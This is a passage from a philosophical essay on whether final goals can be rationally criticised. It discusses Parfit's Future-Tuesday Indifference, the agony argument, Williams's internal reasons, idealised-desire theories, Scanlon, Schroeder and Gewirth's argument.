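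In the other version, the man is indifferent to Tuesday pain every day of the week, including Tuesday. He feels the pain but remains calm, like a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the heat of burning coals. Street calls this agent Indy and supposes that a bizarre evolutionary history made him this way. It seems quite sensible for Indy to book his operations for Tuesdays, when pain doesn't trouble him.

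Chappell objects that Indy is no longer an example of what Parfit had in mind. If Indy were locked in a dungeon with no way of telling the date, he might notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His preferences could be responding to this change in what pain is like for him rather than to the day. To test whether the day itself can be worth caring about, we need an example in which pain is just as bad on Tuesdays as on other days.

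Chappell imagines an agent whose psychology is the same all week and whose preferences are about Tuesday as such. If he wrongly believes that it isn't Tuesday, pain is as agonising for him as on any other day. We offer him a choice. We can wait until Tuesday, brainwash him into thinking it is Wednesday, and use a machine to give him intense suffering. Or we can wait until Wednesday and use the machine to give him moderate suffering.

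An agent who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the intense suffering. Chappell asks whether Indy would. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and only seemed indifferent because he had never suffered on one. If he chooses the intense suffering, he can't say that the pain won't trouble him, and only that claim made him look reasonable.

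I think Chappell's case works against the calm version, because it puts the suffering back.

The case also avoids the conflict between selves. The agent's final preferences never change, and he objects to the machine on the day only because we have deceived him about the date. Street could still reply that we don't clearly understand a person who knowingly agrees to suffer terribly because of a date he won't even be aware of. But that would be a reason to doubt whether we can judge the case at all, and it wouldn't defend the man.

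### Ordinary attitudes to time

Chappell concludes that genuine Future-Tuesday Indifference seems intuitively as irrational as ever. A principle supporting this intuition would be useful, but Adams (1989) complains that Parfit gives little help in finding general criteria for which aims are rational. An obvious candidate is that the timing of an experience is never in itself a reason to care less about it. This principle implies that Future-Tuesday Indifference and the bias towards the near are irrational, but it implies the same about an attitude that most people find perfectly reasonable.

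*Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* (Phillips 2021) quotes another of Parfit's examples. A patient wakes up in a hospital where surgeons operate without anaesthetic and then give a drug that erases the memory of it. The nurse can't remember whether this patient had ten hours of surgery yesterday or will have one hour later today. In his place, most of us would hope for the ten hours yesterday. We would prefer much more pain to less because it was over, which philosophers call future-bias.

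Many philosophers think future-bias is obviously rational, while near-bias is widely thought irrational. Phillips believes nobody has yet explained how both judgments can be right. She argues that future-biased preferences can't be assessed as rational or irrational. She also notes that economists and psychologists are less willing than philosophers to call near-bias irrational, since more of them think preferences can be faulted only for their structure.

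Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, tries to get beyond these clashing intuitions. He imagines Victoria, who counts past pleasures and pains at a fifth of what she counts future ones. On Friday she is deciding how to spend an hour on Saturday. Sunbathing is worth 10 to her. Mowing the lawn would be unpleasant (−10), but a neat lawn is worth 15, so mowing is worth 5 overall. She sunbathes. Once the hour is over, the pleasure counts for only 2, whereas mowing would now come to −2 + 15 = 13, so she wishes she had mowed the lawn, even though she has learned nothing new and values a neat lawn as much as before.

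Dougherty argues that it is irrational to make trades at exchange rates that shift like this, though he admits that some readers don't share his intuitions about Victoria. Even if Dougherty is right, Victoria's fault is a kind of inconsistency over time. Chappell's agent doesn't have this fault, because he gives Tuesday pain the same weight before, during and after. The case against this agent still depends on our finding it absurd to care about Tuesdays.

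### The agony argument

Parfit's later book *On What Matters* (2011) aims a more general argument at subjectivism about reasons. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, calls it the Agony Argument and takes it to be Parfit's favourite. It runs:

1. Everyone has reason now to want to avoid future agony.
2. Subjective theories cannot guarantee that everyone has this reason.
3. So subjective theories are false.

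According to an older objection to subjectivism, everyone has reason to be moral, whatever they care about. Many subjectivists deny this. Sobel points out that it is much harder to deny that everyone has reason to avoid agony, which gives Parfit's argument an advantage.

The second premise depends on Parfit's understanding of agony as a sensation that one intensely dislikes. Parfit thinks that we have no reason to like or dislike a sensation, but that once we dislike it, we have reason to avoid it. Subjectivists can explain why someone in agony has a reason to end it, since that person will want it to stop. Future agony is harder for them to explain because we can dislike a sensation only while we are having it. Someone might know that agony is coming and have no desire now to avoid it, even after ideal deliberation. The theories Parfit is attacking base reasons on present desires, so they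 imply that this person has no reason to avoid the agony.

*Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer 2020) gives a less exotic example. A young mountaineer jumps from rock to rock along the edge of a cliff without a rope. You tell him that a fall could put him in a wheelchair for life, and he replies that he couldn't care less. If only his present desires count, it is hard to say what reason he has to be careful.

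Chappell finds the agony argument persuasive but thinks its conclusion is stronger than it needs to be. In *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010), he notes that the argument seems to be directed at nihilists as well as subjectivists, since nihilists think nobody has reason to do anything and so reject the first premise. Chappell would rather attack the positive claims that subjectivism entails. His example is Bob, who is wondering whether to torture a puppy. If Bob most wants to torture it after full reflection, a simple subjectivist has to say that he has most reason to do so, a claim that even a nihilist can reject.

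### Sobel's reply for the subjectivist

Sobel accepts that everyone has reason to avoid future agony and argues that subjectivists can explain why. Parfit had said subjectivists can't appeal to likes and dislikes, because these aren't desires. Sobel thinks this misses the point of the dispute, which is whether our reasons ultimately come from our being for or against things, or from standards independent of those attitudes. Disliking a sensation is a way of being against it, so subjectivists can appeal to dislikes whether or not they are desires. *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons* (Sobel 2019) builds on this idea, starting with matters of taste, such as a favourite whisky, where people have reason to choose something because they favour it.

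Sobel proposes the Reasons Transfer Principle, which holds that if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to make it easier to get later. The man in Parfit's story will have a reason on Tuesday to avoid the pain, so he has a reason now to choose Wednesday. Chappell's agent will hate what the machine does to him, so he has a reason now to choose the moderate suffering. Indy won't mind the pain, so he can choose Tuesday. The principle fits the common reaction to all three agents without implying that any goal is worth having for its own sake.

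Parfit would deny that a subjectivist can use such a principle. The philosopher Michael Smith had argued that someone with Future-Tuesday Indifference draws an arbitrary distinction, which makes his desires less coherent and unified. Parfit replied that a distinction is arbitrary only when no fact about the things distinguished gives us a reason to draw it. So anyone who calls this man's distinction arbitrary is claiming that an ordeal's painfulness is a reason to care about it and its date is not, and subjectivists deny that there are reasons of this kind.

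Sobel answers that his principle doesn't prescribe what anyone should care about in the first place. It starts from whatever the agent will care about, just as the requirement to take the means to one's ends starts from whatever those ends are. If Parfit insists that the resulting view isn't subjectivism, Sobel is happy to give up the name, because all our reasons would still come from concerns that we have no reason to have.

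Shemmer is also a subjectivist, but he rejects the principle. Sobel justifies it on the grounds that following it serves the agent's concerns. Shemmer calls this circular, because the question was whether future concerns should count now. Sobel also argues that they should count because they belong to the same person. Shemmer replies that his birthday in ten years is his too, but he has no reason to celebrate it today. He also imagines one day losing all his intellectual interests and devoting himself to making money. He doesn't see why he must start working towards that life now if it doesn't attract him.

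The money example is a good objection to the principle in its general form. Sobel notes that a narrower principle, covering only reasons to avoid agony, would be enough to answer Parfit. But a principle that singles out agony needs to explain why agony is special, and Parfit would readily offer an explanation. Shemmer thinks that future reasons sometimes count now and sometimes don't, depending on how stable our attitudes towards the future ought to be. This view is closer to how people live, but it means giving up the claim that everyone always has reason to avoid future agony.

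The agony argument is therefore a serious problem for subjectivists who count only present desires, because they have to deny something that seems obvious to almost everyone. It is a much weaker objection to the broader idea that all reasons come from what agents are for and against.

### A bare urge and a cruel aim

Parfit argues that subjectivists recognise too few reasons, but Warren Quinn, in "Putting Rationality in its Place" (1993), suggests that they recognise too many. He imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music, the news or anything else. Quinn thinks this state gives him no reason to turn on a radio. If a desire is only a disposition to act, it is hard to see why any desire should give us a reason. Quinn thinks we also need to see something good in what we are doing.

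A subjectivist can reply that the radio man lacks the kind of desire that gives reasons. Sobel, for instance, thinks reasons come from favouring something while accurately informed about what it is like, and the radio man need not favour anything about a playing radio. If the urge makes him miserable until he gives in to it, he does have a reason to turn the radio on, but that reason comes from the misery. Parfit makes a similar point about a claustrophobic person who knows he is in no danger but has reason to leave the room because he hates being there.

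This reply is reasonable, and it works because the radio man's urge is so empty. It doesn't help with Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula, an emperor whose sole aim is to make others suffer as much as possible. Caligula can delight in other people's suffering, know exactly what it is like and approve of his aim on reflection. If informed favouring gives people reasons, he seems to have a reason to torture.

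He also lacks the faults of the man who ignores Tuesdays. He can want everyone to suffer equally on every day of the week, so he draws no arbitrary line. And no future self of his will wish he had been kinder, so the Reasons Transfer Principle gives him no reason to stop.

The man who ignores Tuesdays is better evidence than Caligula that a goal can be irrational, even though Caligula's goal is much worse. Most people feel sure that something has gone badly wrong with Caligula, but it is hard to tell whether they are noticing a failure of reason or are just appalled by him. The man who ignores Tuesdays harms only himself, so moral horror is less likely to distort our judgment of him.

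### From one's own pain to other people's

If Future-Tuesday Indifference is irrational, then a goal can be irrational without any incoherence or false belief. Caligula's defenders could then no longer say that goals are never open to rational criticism, though they could still say that nothing is wrong with his.

Parfit's examples imply little about whether rationality requires concern for other people. He describes a man with Within-a-Mile Altruism, who cares greatly about everyone living less than a mile from his home and very little about anyone further away. After a flood, this man will give generously to victims within a mile but won't help those at a mile and a quarter. Parfit calls this pattern irrational because whether a suffering stranger is just inside or just outside the mile makes no difference. Yet he says that having no concern for others at all, "though deplorable, may not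 be irrational."

So the generous man is irrational and the man who helps nobody may not be. The generous man could correct his fault by caring about people further away, but he could also correct it by ceasing to care about his neighbours. Jo had the same sort of choice when she could either give up the murder or pick up the cleaver. The objection to arbitrary lines tells us not to distinguish between cases without a reason, and "this pain will be mine" looks like a much better reason than "this person lives a mile and a quarter away". (Parfit leaves open a stronger claim, that rationality requires everyone to care about morality and about the needs of others.)

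An objectivist could argue from the explanation of the Tuesday case instead of from the verdict. If the man has reason to avoid agony on Tuesday because of what agony is like, then perhaps he also has reason to prevent strangers' agony, since it is like that for them too. This argument is more promising, but subjectivists can accept the verdict and reject the explanation. On Sobel's account, the reason comes from the man's own future dislike, which does not give him a reason to prevent a stranger's agony. Even someone who agrees that the nature of agony gives us reasons could hold that it gives each person a reason to avoid only their own.

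Nagel suggested that any good rationale for giving weight to one's own future concerns would also be a rationale for giving weight to other people's. Sobel replies that an agent is a creature that lasts through time, so its future concerns are its own in a way that a stranger's concerns are not. Shemmer attacks this step by pointing out that his future birthday is also his own. If Shemmer is right, Sobel needs another explanation of why our future concerns count now, and he can't assume that it won't also apply to other people's concerns. Nagel can't assume that it will, because a subjectivist can say that neither our own future concerns nor other people's concerns give us a reason unless we already care about them.

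## Reasons that depend on what the agent wants

Subjectivists hold that an agent has reasons only if it already cares about something, but they don't have to accept its desires as they are. Their view seems to leave no basis for criticizing goals, since an agent that cares only about suffering would have reasons to cause it. However, Hume allowed that an argument can remove a passion, and his successors have tried to base as much criticism of goals as they can on that point.

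### Hume's two grounds

Hume calls a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or when we choose the wrong means to satisfy it. Both involve mistakes about the facts. We may be wrong about what exists, as when a man lies awake in fear of a burglar and the noise is only the cat, or about what causes what. Hume gives the example of wanting a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent. If someone convinces him that it doesn't, he stops wanting it. Once we see the mistake, he says, "our passions yield to our reason without any opposition."

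Neither ground gives us much reason to fault a final goal. Hume wanted the fruit because he thought it would taste good, and after learning that he was wrong, he still wants things that taste good. The agent that wants suffering for its own sake has no such mistake to correct.

Some Hume scholars find an account of rational final goals in his discussion of the calm passions and of the steady, general viewpoint from which we correct for our biases. Calm passions are settled concerns, such as kindness to children, that move us without much feeling. But Hume brings them in to explain a mistake. He says that because we hardly feel them, we attribute their effects to reason. A lifelong plan to ruin a rival can be as calm as kindness to children, and Hume never says that calmness would make it rational. The steady viewpoint corrects our praise and blame, but Hume admits that our passions do not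 readily change to match.

### Petrol, gin and Owen Wingrave

Bernard Williams gave subjectivists their best-known argument in *Internal and External Reasons* (1981). The paper distinguishes two ways of understanding a statement such as "Anna has a reason to leave". On the internal interpretation, the statement is true only if leaving would serve some motive Anna has, while on the external interpretation it can be true whatever her motives are.

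On the simplest internal theory, we have a reason to do whatever will satisfy one of our desires. Williams shows that this is too simple with the case of a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. If he mixes it with tonic and drinks it, his desire and his belief explain why, in the way that reasons explain actions. Still, it would be very odd to say that he has a reason to drink petrol, and Williams decides that the man only thinks he has one. A desire gives no reason if it depends on a false belief, or if the agent is wrong to think that the action will satisfy it. People can also have reasons they don't know about, because they are ignorant of some relevant fact or of something in themselves.

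Williams calls everything that can motivate an agent the agent's subjective motivational set. It includes ordinary desires, dispositions to evaluate things, patterns of emotional reaction, loyalties and projects, none of which has to be selfish. He also defines deliberation broadly, to include finding means to ends, fitting two aims together by putting them in the right order, and working out what would count as an entertaining evening. Deliberation can also remove a desire, as when someone pictures an outcome more concretely and stops wanting it. In Williams's later formulation, an agent has a reason to do something only if a sound deliberative route leads to it from the agent's existing motivational set.

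On this view, we can still often tell people that they are wrong about their reasons. Suppose a man refuses medicine he needs and says he doesn't care about his health. We can still say he has a reason to take it if we suspect that at some level he wants to be well. But if he truly doesn't care about his health, has made no mistake, and couldn't come to care about it by deliberating, Williams thinks he has no reason in the internal sense to take it.

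His example of an external claim comes from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insists that he must join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life. If his family said that there was a reason for him to enlist, they wouldn't take it back on learning that nothing in his motivational set favoured enlisting. Williams argues that such a claim can't be true:

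1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he could act on it, and it would then help to explain why he enlisted.
2. Only something that motivates Owen can explain what he does intentionally.
3. An external reason holds whether or not anything motivates him. So it can't explain his action by itself, though his believing in it might.
4. If he came to believe that family honour was a reason to enlist, he would have a new motive. But then he would also have an internal reason.
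5. The defender of external reasons must therefore say how Owen could acquire this belief by thinking correctly, and not just because his family's speeches had moved him. That amounts to claiming that rational deliberation would motivate him to enlist, whatever he wanted at the start.
6. Deliberation needs some motive to start from. If it could take Owen from his present motives to enlisting, he had an internal reason all along. If it couldn't, it is hard to see what would make the change of mind rational.

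Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are false, or incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else. It may be sensible to tell a man that he is cruel or selfish, or that things would be a lot nicer if he changed. But Williams thinks that calling the man irrational is "bluff" once we have given up looking for anything in him that our reasons could appeal to.

Readers disagree about how the argument works. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* distinguishes four versions of the standard reading, finds weaknesses in all of them and proposes another. On any reading close to the one above, the last step requires a boundary between deliberating from one's motives and acquiring new ones, and Williams admits that he can't draw it sharply. He sees a continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion, and thinks a good theory should preserve this vagueness.

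A critic could attack at this point without defending external reasons. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* describes one such strategy, which tries to show that the doctrine fails on its own terms because of its commitment to a rationally sound deliberative route. Suppose a film about life on a hospital ward turns the malicious nurse into a kind man. He had a reason to be kind before he saw the film if we count his change of heart as deliberation, but not if we count it as conversion. The theory's verdict on his goal therefore depends on a classification that his motivational set doesn't determine.

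### How much reason can do

Christine Korsgaard thinks Williams has assumed his conclusion. Her *Skepticism about practical reason* (1996) separates two doubts about whether reason can direct action. Content scepticism is doubt that principles of reason can give us any real guidance about what to do, and motivational scepticism is doubt about how far reason can move us to do it. According to Russell's *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, her main claim is that motivational scepticism has no force unless we already accept content scepticism.

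Korsgaard agrees that reasons must be able to motivate, but only in the sense that they "must be capable of motivating rational persons". A consideration that doesn't move you may still be a reason for you, because something like rage, grief or illness may be keeping you from thinking rationally. Korsgaard thinks Hume missed this possibility even in ordinary reasoning about means and ends. If a woman sees an obvious and easy way to get what she wants and does nothing, Hume has to say that she doesn't really want it, or that she wants something else more. Korsgaard thinks she may just be irrational. We can imagine a creature that works out how to get what it wants but isn't motivated to do it.

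So even means-end reasoning works only on agents that respond to reason. The motivational set of every rational agent might then also include a capacity to respond to other principles of reason, if there are any. Deliberation could then start from something other than the agent's desires. As Russell explains her reply, Williams can rule this out only by assuming that the motivational set contains nothing but ends and desires.

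Russell objects that Korsgaard explains why reason sometimes fails to move people, but when it succeeds she says only that they are rational. Similarly, dampness might explain why a flame fails to light something flammable, but we can still ask how flames make things burn at all. Korsgaard compares practical reason to belief, where nobody demands a special mechanism to explain why a rational person accepts the conclusion of a sound argument. Russell answers that practical reason, unlike belief, is meant to set a body in motion.

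We can fairly ask how reason could move us, but the lack of an explanation doesn't show that it can't. Humeans also have to explain why having desires and knowing how to satisfy them leads to action, since Korsgaard imagines a creature that has both and still does nothing. Her objection therefore seems right. Williams's argument limits reasons to what the agent wants only if we already know that reason has no principles of its own. But the objection doesn't supply such a principle, and until somebody does (Korsgaard tries elsewhere, starting from the nature of agency), it gives us no grounds for calling the malicious nurse irrational.

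### What a better-informed self would want

Williams corrects the agent's false beliefs and gives some role to her imagination. Other subjectivists idealise the agent more. Smith (2009), in *Internal Reasons*, holds that it is part of the meaning of "desirable" that an act is desirable for someone if she would want to do it were she fully rational. He cites Rawls and Richard Brandt as predecessors.

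Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), is a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. The agent repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they bear on the desire. Nobody praises, scolds or rewards her, because Brandt wants only the facts to influence the desire. The desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise. The repetition matters because passions don't always yield as promptly as Hume claimed. A woman who knows that her neighbour's spaniel has never bitten anyone may keep crossing the road to avoid it until she has reminded herself of this often enough when she sees it.

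Allan Gibbard pointed out that picturing facts vividly can change what people want without seeming to make them more rational. Someone who dwelt on what was happening inside other diners' stomachs might lose all desire to eat in company. An honest official might start taking bribes if he pictured in detail everything the money would buy.

Peter Railton's *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003) defines what is good for an agent A by means of an imaginary adviser, A+, who is A with full knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited imagination and faultless means-end reasoning. A's good is what A+ would want himself to want if he were to find himself in A's position. This can differ from what A+ wants for himself. For example, A may badly need a guidebook or a medical check-up that A+, with his full knowledge, has no use for.

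Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of him, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. The real Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he sees a sign for 7-Up and drinks several bottles because the taste is familiar. By morning he feels much better, and after a few more trips he has learned to want clear drinks whenever he feels that way, though he may never understand why. Railton uses the story to argue that facts about what is good for people can help explain how their desires change.

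Hume could have dealt with most of Lonnie's problem, since Lonnie wanted the milk largely in order to feel better. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives an example in which information seems to change a final goal. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be doomed. She may want a life with him for its own sake, but she would stop wanting it if she could see what it would be like.

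The malicious nurse might also change. If he wants his patients to die because he thinks they are all malingerers who despise him, learning the facts may rid him of that desire. But suppose he has no such belief. His adviser, Nurse-Plus, knows exactly how the illness feels, how the family will grieve and where the nurse's hatred came from. Nurse-Plus may want the nurse to give up his goal in order to stay out of prison, but that advice is about protecting the nurse, and it would no longer apply in a hospital that never checked its records. Full information, good imagination and sound means-end reasoning don't guarantee that Nurse-Plus will object to the goal itself.

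Railton is a moral realist, but he accepts results of this kind. He thinks that moral requirements can apply to a rational agent who has no reason to obey them. He borrows a character from Hume, the sensible knave, who cheats and steals whenever it suits him. The knave can admit that his attitude is unjust and ask, "But what is that to me?" He understands what justice is and why other people care about it. His schemes depend on telling truly just people from those who only appear just, so learning more about justice would make him better at cheating and stealing.

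### Whether informed agents would agree

Michael Smith once hoped to show that agents like these must have made a mistake. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) restates the argument of his 1994 book, *The Moral Problem*. In that argument, final desires are open to criticism if they aren't suitably general or don't belong to a coherent and unified set. People could meet these standards and still want very different things, so Smith added that a desire escapes criticism only if everyone who met the other standards would converge on it.

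Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, finds two claims here: first, that nobody has any reasons unless the desires of fully rational agents would converge, and second, that we can be fairly confident they would.

On Smith's understanding, we converge when each of us wants the same sort of thing for himself or herself. This is different from agreeing about how the world should go. If you and I both want you to have the larger slice of cake, we agree about the cake, but we don't converge, because you want the slice for yourself and I don't. Convergence seems hopeless for tastes, since no amount of information will get everyone to prefer chocolate to vanilla. Smith answers that an agent's tastes are part of the circumstances, so a beer drinker and a wine drinker can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to the wine bar. Sobel thinks this answer is clever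 because it lets an opponent of Hume handle tastes about as well as Hume's followers do.

But some preferences aren't tastes. Gibbard dislikes spinach, but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. He also opposes cruelty, and wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. He calls this second kind of preference an ideal. Sobel argues that full convergence would require rational agents to agree about which of their preferences are ideals and to share the same ideals. This includes ideals that aren't moral. For example, some people want to keep dressing fashionably even if they stop caring how they look, but they don't think badly dressed people are irrational. For rational agents to converge fully, becoming rational would apparently have to eliminate every personal ideal of this sort.

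A single fully informed and coherent agent who held on to a different ideal would refute the claim that all such agents converge, and Gibbard's coherent Caligula seems to be one. Nobody can observe fully rational agents, so the evidence has to be indirect. If careful people tended to agree more as they learned more, that would support convergence. But there seems to be plenty of lasting disagreement among people who know the facts and reason well, which counts against it.

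If Caligula's desires did not converge with those of other rational agents, Smith's theory would imply that he had no reason to torture anyone and that nobody had a reason to stop him, because it makes reasons depend on that convergence. Sobel describes an agent who follows Smith's procedure perfectly but, according to Smith, has no reasons at all because other rational agents have arrived at different desires.

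Smith's main argument for requiring convergence was that without it, our reasons would depend on what each of us happened to want, which is arbitrary, and arbitrary facts can't justify anything. Sobel replies that his preference for chocolate ice cream is arbitrary in this way and still gives him a reason to choose chocolate. Humeans believe that all reasons depend on such desires, so calling the desires arbitrary only restates the disagreement. Smith also argued that without convergence, people who discuss reasons would be talking past each other, each about reasons relative to themselves. But if Humeans are right, two people arguing about whether Anna has a reason to leave are both talking about Anna's motivations.

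Smith still thinks that reason can criticise final desires, but he now says that his answer in *The Moral Problem* was wrong and that the approach behind it cannot be made to work. He looks for a better answer in the nature of agency.

### Why a subjectivist should care about information

Smith's critics usually accept that informed desires are the ones that matter. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch challenged subjectivists to justify this assumption. If desires create reasons, he asked, why should the relevant desires belong to a well-informed self who doesn't exist?

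Sobel explains the challenge with Enoch's comparison to a watch. Giving a watch a new battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a good battery helps the watch track it. If the time were whatever the watch read, any reading would be right and we would have no reason to improve it. Similarly, if people's desires are a guide to what is worth wanting, it makes sense to inform people before consulting those desires. But if desires make things worth wanting, uninformed desires should do so just as well as informed ones.

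Subjectivists therefore seem to face a dilemma. Giving authority to actual desires fits their view but leads to absurd results, such as a reason to drink petrol. They get better results by giving authority to informed desires, but this seems to assume that there was already a right answer for those desires to match. Enoch thinks it is ad hoc to choose informed desires just because the results are better. He exempts subjectivists who openly set out to revise our ordinary idea of value, and Sobel points out that these include several of the best-known subjectivists.

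Sobel has a more direct answer. He asks how we would find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. We would have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case the taste of toothpaste spoiled the first. We could do all this without knowing which flavour was her favourite or thinking that any deserved to be. The precautions give her an accurate impression of how each flavour tastes to her, which is already a fact, but not one about what she ought to prefer.

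Sobel thinks information plays the same role in other cases. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she falsely imagines, which nobody can give her. A subjectivist who thinks that wanting something makes it good for you has an obvious reason to check that it really is what you want. The appeal to informed desires also doesn't seem designed to produce particular answers, since critics have always complained that nobody can tell what a fully informed self would want.

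Enoch also argues that subjectivists are committed to actual desires by default, because they want a person's good to suit the person as they actually are. Sobel replies that butter pecan ice cream can suit you even if you have never tried it and don't want it. Visitors to a strange town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be weird to refuse to ask because the desires they would form on hearing the answer were alien to them. If only the motives that actually move people could give them reasons, nobody could fail to act on a reason, but people plainly do.

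This is a convincing defence of giving people accurate information about what an outcome would be like, although it may be impossible to give them all of it. In Sobel's own example, nobody could compare all her possible first kisses, because after a few she would no longer be someone who had never kissed anyone. But the defence justifies less idealisation than some subjectivists want. The need for accuracy is no obvious reason to require that desires be general and unified, as Smith did. And if we inform people only so that their desires fit the real nature of what they want, the malicious nurse's desires still count, since he knows exactly what he would be getting.

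### Starting with reasons

An objectivist will say that if the nurse understands his patients' deaths accurately and still wants them, the fault is in him and not in his information. Parfit and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon hold that a reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing or wanting something. They take counting in favour as basic and don't define it in terms of desires. On their view, the fact that an operation will be agony counts against it, whether or not anyone cares.

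In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon describes feeling drawn to advertisements for a new computer while believing that it would be no real use to him. When he feels the urge, the computer's features keep seeming like reasons to buy it, but he doesn't think the urge gives him a reason. Scanlon believes that many desires consist largely in this tendency to see something as a reason. If so, a desire can be mistaken in much the way a visual impression can, and Hume was wrong to think that a passion represents nothing.

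Parfit (2006) makes a related point using a story about R. M. Hare, whose friend had become convinced that nothing matters. Hare told him that the word "matters" expresses concern, and asked whose concern he meant. Like nearly everybody else, the friend was concerned about several things, and he ate a hearty breakfast the next morning. Parfit doubts that Hare's reply would help someone who really wondered whether anything mattered. Such a person knows that he cares about things, and wants to know whether he has any reason to.

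Scanlon is less willing than Parfit to call people irrational, and reserves the word for those who fail to respond to reasons they themselves recognise. The malicious nurse recognises no reason to spare his patients. An objectivist who uses the word as Scanlon does can therefore agree with Williams that calling the nurse irrational would be bluff, and still say that the nurse fails to see a decisive reason to stop.

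Subjectivists object that this leaves the most important thing unexplained. Smith compares Scanlon's theory with his own earlier one. In both, something is desirable when the desire for it has a certain feature. For Smith, that feature was immunity to reasoned criticism, which he hoped to explain in terms of truth, evidence and coherence. For Scanlon, it is that there is a reason for the desire, which Smith counts as a non-natural fact, outside anything that science describes. If the nurse asks why a stranger's agony counts against causing it, Scanlon can describe the agony, but he can't derive the reason from anything else. He could fairly answer that subjectivists also have no deeper principle to explain why wanting something gives you a reason to get it.

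Objectivists face a more specific difficulty with matters of taste. Sobel has argued that they can't plausibly account for these without giving authority to desires. An objectivist can concede this, as in the case of the two people and the dance music, but then has two sources of reasons where subjectivists claim to need only one.

Asarnow's *Rational Internalism* revives Williams's idea that the reasons that justify actions must be connected with the reasons that explain them. Asarnow uses a principle about this connection to argue against theories that analyse reasons in terms of some other kind of normative or evaluative fact, such as facts about what is good. The argument may not apply to Scanlon, who doesn't analyse reasons at all. But he still has to say why facts that hold independently of everyone's motives should be so well suited to explaining what people do when they think clearly.

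### Universal reasons from ordinary desires

Mark Schroeder agrees with subjectivists that reasons depend on desires, but he tries to reach something like the objectivist conclusion that some reasons apply to everyone. Suppose that Katie needs help. Most people think that Ryan has a reason to help her no matter what he wants, and subjectivists have usually had to deny this. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), Schroeder suggests that it could be true because any desire Ryan might have would be enough to give him that reason.

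On Schroeder's theory, a fact is a reason for you to do something if it helps explain why doing it would make something you desire more likely, even slightly. He models moral reasons on our reason to avoid false beliefs. Whether you want new shoes or world peace, you will probably do better if you aren't mistaken about things, so you would still have this reason if you lost any particular desire. If moral reasons work the same way, they depend on your having some desire, but not on which desire it is. Schroeder offers this as a way that universal reasons could fit into a theory based on desires, and doesn't claim to have derived all of morality from it.

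It would be unpleasant if Ryan helped Katie for the sake of his shoes. Schroeder answers that Ryan's reason is just that Katie needs help. Her need is a reason for him because of his desire, but the desire is a background condition that he doesn't have to think about. Smith and Philip Pettit had made a similar point about motivation. When someone helps a person in need, a desire moves her to act, but she attends to the other person's need.

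The theory also implies that we have a great many reasons. For example, it implies that you have a reason to eat your car, because the car contains your recommended daily intake of iron. Schroeder accepts this and says it sounds false only because the reason has almost no weight. He then needs to show that Ryan's reason to help Katie isn't just as weak. On his view, a reason's weight depends on how much weight it is correct to give it in deliberation, not on how strong the desire is or how much the action would promote it. He thinks the correct weight depends on further reasons that everyone who deliberates shares.

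Money helps with almost anything a person could want, so if Katie leaves her purse unguarded, the same sort of argument seems to give everyone a reason to steal it. Schroeder can say that this reason weighs less than the reason to leave the purse alone. But he has to explain the difference in weight by further reasons that also depend on desires, and it isn't clear why those would favour leaving the purse alone.

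It is hard to show that the agent that wants only suffering has any reason to help Katie, let alone a weighty one. Ryan has many desires, and helping Katie would probably promote one of them. This agent has only one desire, and relieving Katie's pain usually makes that desire less likely to be satisfied. The agent might have a reason to help her if winning her trust would let it hurt more people later. But a reason that every agent has, whatever it wants, must also hold when Katie is in pain, nobody is watching and the agent will never meet her again.

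## Arguments that every agent is committed to moral goals

Schroeder tried to derive universal reasons from desires. Constitutivists set desires aside and hold that some norms bind every agent because accepting them is part of being an agent. In *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, Katsafanas (2018) describes agents as becoming committed to certain normative claims just by acting.

To derive a moral requirement, a constitutivist has to start from something that no agent can avoid accepting. If this works, the agent that wants only suffering has accepted, just by acting, a claim that forbids torture, and its goal contradicts that claim. Even moderate Humeans would have to take this charge of incoherence seriously. Jo could become coherent by keeping her murderous aim and picking up the cleaver, but this agent would have to drop its goal, because it can't drop a commitment that comes with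 acting.

### From acting to claiming a right

Alan Gewirth gives a famous argument of this kind in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He puts it in the first person because it concerns what an agent must accept from its own point of view:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose that I have chosen.
2. I regard this purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
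5. So I must claim a right to them.
6. My ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes, so I must accept that every such agent has the same right.

Gewirth uses "right" to mean a claim right, which gives other people duties towards whoever holds it. His conclusion, the Principle of Generic Consistency, requires each agent to respect the freedom and well-being of the people its actions affect, as well as its own.

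The malicious nurse can accept the first four steps. "Good" in the second step means only that he values the purpose enough to pursue it, and he does value his patients' deaths. He needs to be free and reasonably healthy to bring them about, as he would for a different goal, such as gardening.

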